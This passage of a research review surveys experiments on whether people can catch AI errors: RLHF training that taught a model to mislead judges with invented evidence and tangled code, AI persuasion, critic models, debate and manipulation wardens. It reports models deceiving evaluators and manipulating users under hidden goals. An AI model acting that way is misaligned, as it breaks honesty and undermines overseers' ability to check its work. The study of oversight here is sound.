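In a 1960 study, the English psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they were confident of it. A typical student guessed "numbers that go up by two", tried 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, heard "yes" each time, and announced the guess. But Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 students got it right at the first announcement.

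Wason saw this as a failure to do what Popper recommended. The students mostly tried triples that fitted their guess. A triple that didn't fit, such as 1, 2, 3, would have refuted the guess immediately, because Wason would have said "yes" to that too.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied in 1987, in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, that the students' strategy is often sensible. They called it positive testing, which means trying cases that should fit if the guess is right. A positive test can refute a guess that covers too many cases. The first leap-year program has this fault because it accepts every year divisible by four. Trying years that it calls leap years will eventually expose the fault at 1900, but trying years that it calls ordinary never will. In Wason's task, by contrast, the obvious guess is narrower than the true rule, so every positive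 test gets a "yes".

Klayman and Ha also showed that positive tests are more likely to expose a wrong guess when the thing we are looking for is rare. Suppose a guess covers 10 cases in 100, the true rule also covers 10, and they share five. A positive test checks one of the 10 cases the guess covers and refutes the guess half the time. A negative test checks one of the other 90, of which only five fit the true rule, so it refutes the guess less than 6 percent of the time. In general, if the guess and the truth cover equal shares of cases, positive tests are more likely to expose an error when that share is below one half.

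The experiment shows that people tend to rely on one type of test, which can't expose a rule that is too narrow. A person checking a machine's rule has the same problem, since they can't tell from the rule itself whether it covers too much or too little. The experiment doesn't show that people are bad at refutation in general.

### Testing someone else's rule

Wason's students were testing their own guesses, whereas a person who checks a machine's answer has no pride invested in it and can spend all their effort looking for faults. Some evidence suggests that this helps.

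Cowley and Byrne (2005), in *When Falsification Is the Only Path to Truth*, gave people a version of the 2-4-6 task in which the rule they tested supposedly came from another participant. People readily looked for cases that would refute it. In a second experiment, people did so more readily when a poor rule was attributed to the imaginary participant than when it was their own. In the first experiment, however, they knew the rule was poor, whereas someone reading a confident answer from a language model usually has no such warning.

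In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) had participants solve reasoning problems and give an argument for each answer. Later, the participants evaluated arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's, but one was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56 percent rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58 percent in the other. They were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong than when it had been right. Suspicion alone would have raised the rejection rate for right and wrong answers alike.

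These results are encouraging for human refuters, but neither experiment tested people against an opponent who knew more than they did. The participants could have solved the problems themselves, and the arguments came from people of about the same ability who had no special training in winning approval.

### Students as oracles for a debugger

Many of the learning systems described earlier query an oracle. Rodler, Jannach and colleagues (2019), in *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?*, studied what happens when the oracle is a person. An ontology here is a set of formal statements about a subject from which a computer can draw conclusions. Like algorithmic debugging, their tool starts from a wrong conclusion and uses a person's answers to questions to find the statement responsible.

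Suppose the statements are that every maths student is a student, every student is a member of the university, every member is an employee, and every employee draws a salary. Anna is a maths student, so the computer concludes that she draws a salary, which is false. Removing any one of the four statements would block the conclusion, so the debugger asks whether Anna is an employee. If the user says no, one of the first three statements must be false, and another question or two will identify it. If the user says yes by mistake, the debugger wrongly reports the fourth statement as false and stops.

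The method always finds the fault if every answer is right. To test how well it works with real users, Rodler and colleagues ran two main experiments with computer science students taking a master's course on the subject. Each student received a plain English description of what the ontology was meant to express, such as how a university is organised, and had to find the faults the experimenters had planted.

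In the first experiment, 29 students had to think up their own test cases, which were statements that should or should not follow from a correct ontology. Of the 244 they wrote, 35 (14 percent) were wrong. The error rate was 10 percent for statements they said should follow and 24 percent for statements they said should not. Only ten students found all five faults.

The tool also displayed a list of possible explanations, each a set of statements that might be at fault. Rodler and colleagues had told all the students to watch the list and mark the correct explanation as soon as they saw it. Five of the 14 students for whom it was always among the top three found it, as did five of the 15 for whom it was further down. The groups are small, but the result casts some doubt on the hope that people will recognise a correct answer that they could not have produced.

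In the second experiment, 23 better-trained students each debugged two ontologies, one by writing test cases and the other by answering the debugger's questions. Answering questions was faster, taking 25 minutes on average instead of 34. It was not significantly more successful, since 17 of the 23 students found all the faults by answering questions and 16 did by writing test cases. Across the experiment, about a quarter of the students made at least one mistake, though the large majority of individual answers were right.

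Both of those facts can be true because the method needs every answer in a session to be correct. The students answered 11.6 questions each on average. If every failure came from a wrong answer and errors were independent, an error rate of just 2.6 percent per answer would produce about six failures in 23 sessions, since 0.974 to the power of 11.6 is about 0.74.

### Questions that people get wrong

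Rodler and colleagues found that about two thirds of the faulty test cases had a complicated logical form. They then gave the students from the first experiment a pen-and-paper exercise. For each formal statement, the students chose one of three translations and distributed their confidence among the options. The correct translation received an average confidence of 0.95 for forms that two experts had classed as easy and 0.55 for the hard forms. The main causes of difficulty were negation and the nesting of one expression inside another, and negating an already complex expression was the hardest case.

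They used this to build a model that predicts how likely a person is to understand a question. The model repeatedly splits a statement into smaller pieces and lowers the score for each negation, restriction or layer of nesting. "Every X is a Y" gets the top score of 1. "No X has the relation *p* to any Z" gets 0.25 when the formula negates the whole relation, but 0.29 when it limits the relation *p* to things that are not Z. The two formulas are logically equivalent, so a debugger can make a question slightly easier without changing its meaning.

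Rodler and colleagues tested the model on the 23 students of the second experiment, who each judged 25 statements true or false from a written description. The model's scores correlated at −0.70 with how difficult the students found each type of statement, 0.52 with their confidence, and 0.36 with the share of correct answers. So the model was much better at predicting which questions students find hard than which they get wrong. It was most useful for identifying easy questions. Students made very few errors on questions with scores close to 1, so a debugger could ask those when it has a choice.

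The debugger couldn't rely on people to say "don't know" when they might be wrong, because the students were poor judges of their own reliability. In the first experiment, they were on average 83 percent confident that they had found the right explanation, but only 34 percent of them had. Those who were wrong were slightly more confident than those who were right.

Still, these conditions were favourable. The students had a text containing the correct answers and training in the formal language, and nobody was trying to mislead them. The debugger's questions came without any argument for either answer.

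### Three minutes to judge an argument

Language models do supply arguments, and training on human feedback rewards the ones people find convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on this effect, compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained this way.

One task was reading comprehension. The model received a question about a passage and two possible answers, picked one answer and argued for it. The judges were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage and three minutes to decide. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would need around 15 minutes to read, so the judges could only search for the relevant part.

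The other task was programming. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem. They could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. Wen and colleagues had removed applicants who did badly in a trial phase, including those who agreed with everything.

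For reading comprehension, the model was trained in two ways, each with a different reward model, the program that stands in for human raters during training. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of passage, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because the judges tended to try two or three simple cases. The correlation between this reward and the human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one human judge and another.

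| Task and source of reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after | All verdicts that were wrong, before | All verdicts that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific feedback | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general feedback | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training the model raised the judges' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely changed how often its answers were right. The miss rates compare the trained and untrained versions on questions that both got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Less effort by the judges can't explain it either, because they used their full three minutes on the reading task with both versions. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

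Training also changed the model's errors. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and judges noticed. Afterwards, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more convincing evidence. On a question about open-access journals, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic figures, and a judge agreed that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

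The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled loops, so judges relied on tests instead of following the logic. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its clear structure made the fault easy to find.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a later study of how people evaluate language models, also found that evaluators relied heavily on surface features such as length, formality and the number of citations. A model can easily produce all of these even when its answer is wrong.

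### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their result as an unintended side effect of ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their retrained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

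They found a likely reason in the code. The training program cut each passage off after fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to determine the answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward model was given only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. So the model usually couldn't find out which answer was right, and the reward model couldn't have rewarded it for being right, which meant that training could only teach it to sound right.

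Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general feedback, a newer model (Llama 3.1), step-by-step reasoning and complete passages for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. In that version, though, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the cuts can't fully explain the original pattern.

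Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes the reply from Wen's side. The reply defends leaving out the passage as a deliberate choice, since real raters often have no time to check a long source, and says that many companies without large computing budgets also cut texts short. This defense has some merit, because a rater who doesn't open the source is in the same position as a reward model that never receives it. But a developer who wanted correct answers would hardly hide the text from the model as well, and the original paper didn't mention that the text had been withheld.

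The programming result has held up better. About 30 percent of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. In an extra experiment, whose results are consistent with the critique, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for answers that were correct instead of answers that appeared correct. Accuracy rose, and the model misled judges far less often.

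The critique concerns what causes convincing errors, not whether people can catch them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment, so we don't know how many of the corrected model's errors people would miss. But Wen and colleagues did collect human verdicts on real arguments. With general feedback, the model got about half of its answers right both before and after training, while *J*, the rate at which judges accept correct answers minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones, fell from about 0.18 to about 0.04. A judge who tossed a coin would score zero. With task-specific feedback, the judges were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, although some of those errors were "unsure" answers, which counted as rejections.

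So careful people who had the source and three minutes to use it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, at least once a model had learned to argue persuasively. More time might have helped a lot. The models were also small and are now old. A better model makes fewer errors, but the ones it still makes could be easier or harder to catch.

### Satisfaction before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (2025) studies advice whose quality becomes clear only later. In a human study set in a marketplace, one group used a model trained on people's immediate feedback, and another used a model trained on feedback that took simulated later outcomes into account. The first group was initially marginally more satisfied, but its satisfaction dropped sharply once users learned how things had turned out (*p* = 4 × 10⁻⁹).

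These users could refute bad advice once they saw its results, but not during the conversation, when ordinary training collects their ratings.

### Persuasion by current models

The largest recent experiments with newer models measured how far the models can move people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A stance on a policy has no correct answer, so these ratings can't be used to count missed errors or false refutations.

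The models were more persuasive than all their human opponents. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. Some of the debaters came back after eight hours of coaching with the model that had beaten them, and still lost by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to a debater's message length and writing speed. Among the people they questioned again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

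The advantage seems to come from the number of claims. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a reader who wanted to check them would have about 23 seconds for each. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether the other side had "lied or made things up", and the answers had almost no correlation with the share of false claims (*r* = 0.05). But nobody had asked participants to look for errors or rewarded them for finding any.

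## Experiments on people who judge with help

A reader who has 23 seconds to check each of a model's claims could use a second model to check them. Experimenters have tested people with help from models that list the faults in an answer, argue for the opposite answer, offer their own answer, or warn of manipulation. Such help can make people accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones, or the reverse, and few of the experiments report both error rates.

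### Critiques and invented faults

A critique is useful because people can often confirm a fault more easily than they can find it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out faults in such summaries. In one of their examples, a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself ends with the words "Minecraft Steve". The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game. Anyone can confirm this from the last line, but a reader skimming the story could easily miss it.

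People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 percent more faults than people who worked alone, and most of the faults they reported came directly from the model. They also found the faults in deliberately misleading summaries 50 percent more often. These fault counts don't measure how often people accepted a bad summary or rejected a good one.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' ability to write critiques was catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A model could apparently detect that an answer was flawed without naming the flaw. Bob was in the same position in the debate about the 600-digit number.

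When a critic is being trained, a rater who can't find the bug in a program can't tell that a critique has missed it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by planting the bugs.

1. A contractor edited a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and described the bug as if a reviewer had found it.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the edited program.
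3. The contractor rated the critiques, knowing which bug they ought to mention.
4. A reward model learned to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the critic to score well with it.

The resulting critic, CriticGPT, examined a program that was supposed to open files only inside the folder */safedir*. The program checked whether a file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, as */safedir2* would.

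CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter reports, and then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless.

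CriticGPT also invented bugs, and its longer critiques contained more of them. In a further test, reviewers started from CriticGPT's draft, often deleting comments and less often adding them. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. CriticGPT found most of the bugs, and the reviewers mainly filtered out its false refutations.

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on programs with known bugs. In ordinary use many programs are correct, so invented faults matter more. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty, and a critic finds a fault in 80 percent of those but also invents one in 20 percent of the correct programs. A reviewer who trusts the critic will reject 80 faulty programs and 180 correct ones.

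More recently, *EduPanel* (2026) examined what people do about the errors they notice. A panel of three AI agents rated teaching videos, the experimenters planted errors among the ratings, and experts then checked them. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. Many who noticed an error did nothing about it. Experts revised 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right.

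Better tools may help people notice more faults. In a controlled study, participants found more faulty AI-written explanations with *ExCritique* (2026), a visual tool for reviewing them in bulk, than with a simpler tool.

A shared critique can also make several judges less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same detailed AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, and the closer agreement could mean that the critique was good. But if the critique overlooked a serious fault, all four people probably missed it too.

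### Early debates before human judges

In a debate, the judge hears criticism of both answers. According to Carro and colleagues, who review the early experiments, Parrish and others found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and others let the debaters, but not the judge, read a source text, and found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and others found in a similar set-up that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

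Access to a text the judge can't see is a weak substitute for superior knowledge. In some of these experiments, the debaters could cite verified quotations, which gave the judge solid evidence. A model that understands more physics than its judge has no comparable way to prove each point.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline for debate to beat. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right half of the time. In one of the experiments it reviews, stronger consultants got judges to agree with them more often and made the judges less accurate. Some researchers have tried a fairer comparison, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but no replies. If judges did as well this way as with a full debate, the benefit would come from hearing both sides, and the rebuttals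 would be unnecessary.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people who already held differing beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9 percent, to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent.

### Can a debate correct a false belief?

Carro and colleagues studied the same question with 507 participants and topics that most people know little about. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each. Each pair had one true statement and one false one.

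A judge first chose between two general beliefs, such as that people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, or that nobody has done so reliably. About half the judges chose the false one. The judge then chose between two specific statements that matched these beliefs. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or funded research into them and gave up because they were not viable. The judge also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

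Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each arguing for one of the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words. The judge read the debate and chose again. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for whichever statement it was given, and the judge could question it. Carro and colleagues told participants not to look anything up.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after | Corrected *p*-value |
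|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 judges) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate (92 judges) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question (89 judges) | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then majority vote (72 groups of three) | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence (72 groups of three) | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 62.2% | 0.369 |
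| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 57.1% | 1.0 |

After a debate, 19 of the 92 judges moved from the wrong statement to the right one, and four moved the other way. After consultancy, in which judges heard only one side, 16 moved towards the truth and 18 moved away from it. Their average confidence still rose by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

This is good evidence that debate moves people in the right direction, but much weaker evidence that they end up reliable. The judges were still right only 57.6 percent of the time, and with 92 judges the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this is not clearly better than chance. Among those who started with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, so most still chose the false statement. The debate group also began ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

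Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with the matching general belief, which may have affected the results. The model that defended the false statement about aviation policy therefore had to claim that nobody had built a working supersonic airliner, while its opponent could bring up Concorde. A dishonest debater free to choose its own story could have found one that was harder to refute.

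Some answers in the answer key are also questionable, because no specialists checked the statements. For example, the key counts it as true that 3D printing has enabled people to make human organs, but whether a judge would be wrong to reject this depends on what counts as an organ.

### Does the correction carry over?

A person who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners existed should do better on other questions about them. Carro and colleagues tested this by giving one group a different question on the same topic after the debate. That group's accuracy was 58.4 percent, almost the same as that of the group that answered the debated question. The researchers conclude that the benefit appears to transfer to related questions.

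The statistics don't support that conclusion. The *p*-value of 1.0 comes from a test of whether these judges did better than chance, corrected for the number of tests. The correction multiplies each *p*-value and caps the result at 1. Without it, the value would be about 0.14, which is still not significant by the usual standard.

The similarity of the two groups is also only weak evidence that the debate's benefit carries over to the related question. The confidence interval for the difference between them runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points. The debate's whole gain on the original question was 16.3 points, so the data are compatible with losing nearly all of it on the related question. The benefit may well carry over, but a larger experiment is needed to show that.

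### Voting, confidence and discussion

Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards by combining the votes of judges who had read the same debate but never met. Most of the gain in the table comes from the debate rather than the vote. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, individual judges were right 58.6 percent of the time after the debate. A majority of three independent jurors with that accuracy would be right about 63 percent of the time, according to the formula behind the jury theorem, and the actual groups were right 62.5 percent of the time.

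Weighting votes by confidence added about three more points. Confidence carries some information, since judges who put theirs at 85 or more were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of the judges were that confident.

Members' initial beliefs mattered far more. The weighted vote was right 86 percent of the time when most members had begun with the true general belief, but only 44 percent when most had begun with the false one. A company that wants a reliable jury would therefore have to know in advance which jurors hold the misconception.

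Discussion did not measurably change people's accuracy. In one condition, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0 percent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. Their confidence rose from 56 to 71 over the whole session. Discussion with two language models, each arguing for one of the statements, produced a small gain that could easily be due to chance.

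### Language models on the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models, most of which had more knowledge of the topics than the people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. This is probably because debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. A model that already has the facts can gain little, and it may abandon a correct answer after reading a clever argument.

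In other runs, the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3 to 60.1 percent after the debates. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate mostly reinforced the assigned belief. Its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when the belief was false and rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent when it was true.

Panels of identical models tended to conform. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. The loss came from panels in which two of the three had started with the true belief. When consensus was not required, a judge who alone had started with the true belief was more likely to give in than one who alone had started with the false belief. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Enlarging a panel from three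 to seven judges made no reliable difference.

### Choosing between a person's verdict and a model's

In all these procedures, the help arrives before the verdict. Another approach collects a person's verdict and a model's verdict separately and chooses between them case by case. Researchers speak of complementarity when the combination beats both. It is possible only if people and models make different mistakes:

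best possible accuracy = share the model gets right + share that only people get right

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with more than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The questions covered specialist knowledge, factual claims, long texts and the detection of deception. The model answered 68.9 percent of the test questions correctly, while the majority answer among three people was correct on 49.9 percent. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions.

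The best rule for choosing between them reached 69.3 percent, 0.4 points more than the model alone. Xu and colleagues calculate that their study had only about a 5 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. The participants were also not specialists, and experts might have corrected the model more often.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 questions on which both people and models make mistakes, most of them closer to the work of overseeing AI. Some asked whether a plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Committees of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 65.3 percent. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions, so someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0 percent. People's errors were also less correlated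 with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60).

No actual method of choosing came close to that ceiling. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, participants and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. The rules relied mostly on confidence, and a model is often confident when it is wrong. On the deception questions in the study by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

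So the human verdicts are useful, but somebody has to know when to rely on them. That requires judging whether the model is wrong, which is the judgement the arrangement was supposed to provide.

### What happens when people see the model's answer

Xu and colleagues let people correct a model's answers to the questions where it was least confident, showing them its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7 percent.

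Most of the gain came from accepting good suggestions. People improved by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

Shi and colleagues offered three suggestions in random order and without the model's confidence, to make people less likely to defer to one of them, but this didn't work. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 percent without help to 20.6 percent with it. On questions that Sonnet got right, help raised people's accuracy by 7.3 points. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell only from 62.5 to 61.7 percent.

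Overall accuracy can rise while people get worse at catching the machine's errors. Shi and colleagues also had Gemini split each question into smaller ones, answer those it was confident about and leave the rest to people. People's overall accuracy rose to 64.5 percent, but on the questions Gemini got wrong it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. The committees also passed more unsafe plans with either form of help. They missed 10.3 percent of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 18.8 percent with the three suggestions and 15.1 percent with the split questions. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused these differences.

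Dividing a question into subtasks can also leave out what the question was meant to find out. In the study by Xu and colleagues, it helped with long texts but did not help detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be deceiving somebody, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

Changing how advice is presented may affect how much people trust it without making them better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice. With one, people overrode 43.8 percent of the wrong advice and 32.2 percent of the correct advice; with another, they overrode 35.4 percent and 22.6 percent. The difference between the two rates, *J*, was about 0.12 in both cases. The second group missed more errors and made fewer false refutations, but was no better at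 distinguishing wrong advice from correct advice.

Advice also discourages people from admitting ignorance, even though an "I don't know" does much less damage to a learner than a confident wrong answer. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to an AI's advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Rewards for accuracy made them more careful, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without the advice.

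One promising alternative is to show people search results and evidence without the model's verdict. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and others, who found that people relied on a model more appropriately under this condition. Another is to record the person's own verdict before showing any advice. Both would keep people from simply copying the model's errors.

### A model that warns of manipulation

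A helper can also comment on the conversation instead of the answer. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second model that reads a person's chat with an AI and privately warns the person when it detects manipulation. The warden cannot block anything, and the person can ignore its warnings.

In the trial, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's advice: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to present and how much access to give a coding program. In two of the decisions, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. Half of the design used a warden. The warden ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than Gemini 3 Flash, which did the manipulating.

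The manipulating model succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios. In the hiring scenario it was 19 points and not statistically significant.

The warden also interfered with honest advice, lowering the share of good decisions in those chats by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring scenario, it often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the choice. Some other interventions did little harm. For instance, people who refused to give a coding program access to a whole folder usually offered to upload the particular files it needed.

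If every bad decision costs the same, the warden is worth having when the share *q* of manipulative chats satisfies

35.0*q* > 8.6(1 − *q*), or *q* > 20%

If manipulation were rarer than that, the warden's false alarms would do more harm than its warnings prevented. A bank that expects one attempted fraud in a thousand conversations would need a warden far better at telling fraud from good offers, unless a successful fraud costs the bank much more than refusing a good offer.

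### Known answers and untrained opponents

Experimenters need known answers to score a judge, so they use questions that somebody can already settle. The usual design, called sandwiching, places the model between a non-expert, who judges with its help, and an expert, whose verdict serves as the standard. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but disputes about whether a model is scheming have no known answers to score against, and the judge may lack the necessary concepts as well as the facts.

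The tasks are also short. Carro and colleagues chose questions that are hard because the facts are unfamiliar, and that involve little reasoning. An obfuscated argument, whose flaw is somewhere among thousands of steps, doesn't fit into three turns of 100 words, so good results on such debates are weak evidence that an honest debater could expose one.

The debaters and manipulators had not been trained on these judges' responses either. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 without further training and assigned it the statements to defend, so their results describe average claims, not the worst ones a debater could find. Wachowiak and colleagues likewise gave an existing model a hidden goal and instructions. CriticGPT was trained on human ratings, but the raters knew which bug it was supposed to find.

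Wen and colleagues found that judges without help missed far more of a model's errors after the model had been trained for human approval. A comparable test of debate would train the debaters on people's verdicts for many rounds, let them choose which false claims to defend, and measure both error rates after each round.

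## Experiments in which a weaker model stands in for the human judge

Training debaters on people's verdicts would be slow and expensive. A run of 100 training steps with 500 debates each needs 50,000 verdicts, which would take more than 8,000 hours at ten minutes per debate. Researchers therefore often use a weaker language model to judge debates between stronger ones. Carro and colleagues, for example, analysed 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models. Most of these experiments use mathematics, code or puzzles with known answers, which the researchers hide from the judge and can use to count its errors.

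The results carry over to people only if the weaker model makes roughly the same errors as a person and lags behind the debaters roughly as a person would lag behind a far more capable machine. Both conditions are doubtful, because the judge and the debaters often have similar designs and training data. Carro and colleagues also found that people gained from debates that either didn't help several model judges or made them worse. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next. In that case the weaker model is the real judge, so the experiments test it directly.

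### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In the debates that had helped judges most, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others extended the experiments to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it did not consistently do better with debate than by answering alone.

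Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which debate helps. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its answer. A second copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy condition, the judge saw only the proposer's answer and argument, and in another condition it saw only the answer. Because no model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, consultancy was a stronger baseline here than it usually is.

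The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for identifying right answers and one for identifying wrong ones. If a judge accepts all 100 answers when only 70 are right, its accuracy is 70 percent, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because it scores 0.82 on the right answers and zero on the wrong ones.

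The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer itself, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for debate second.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points | Judge checked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
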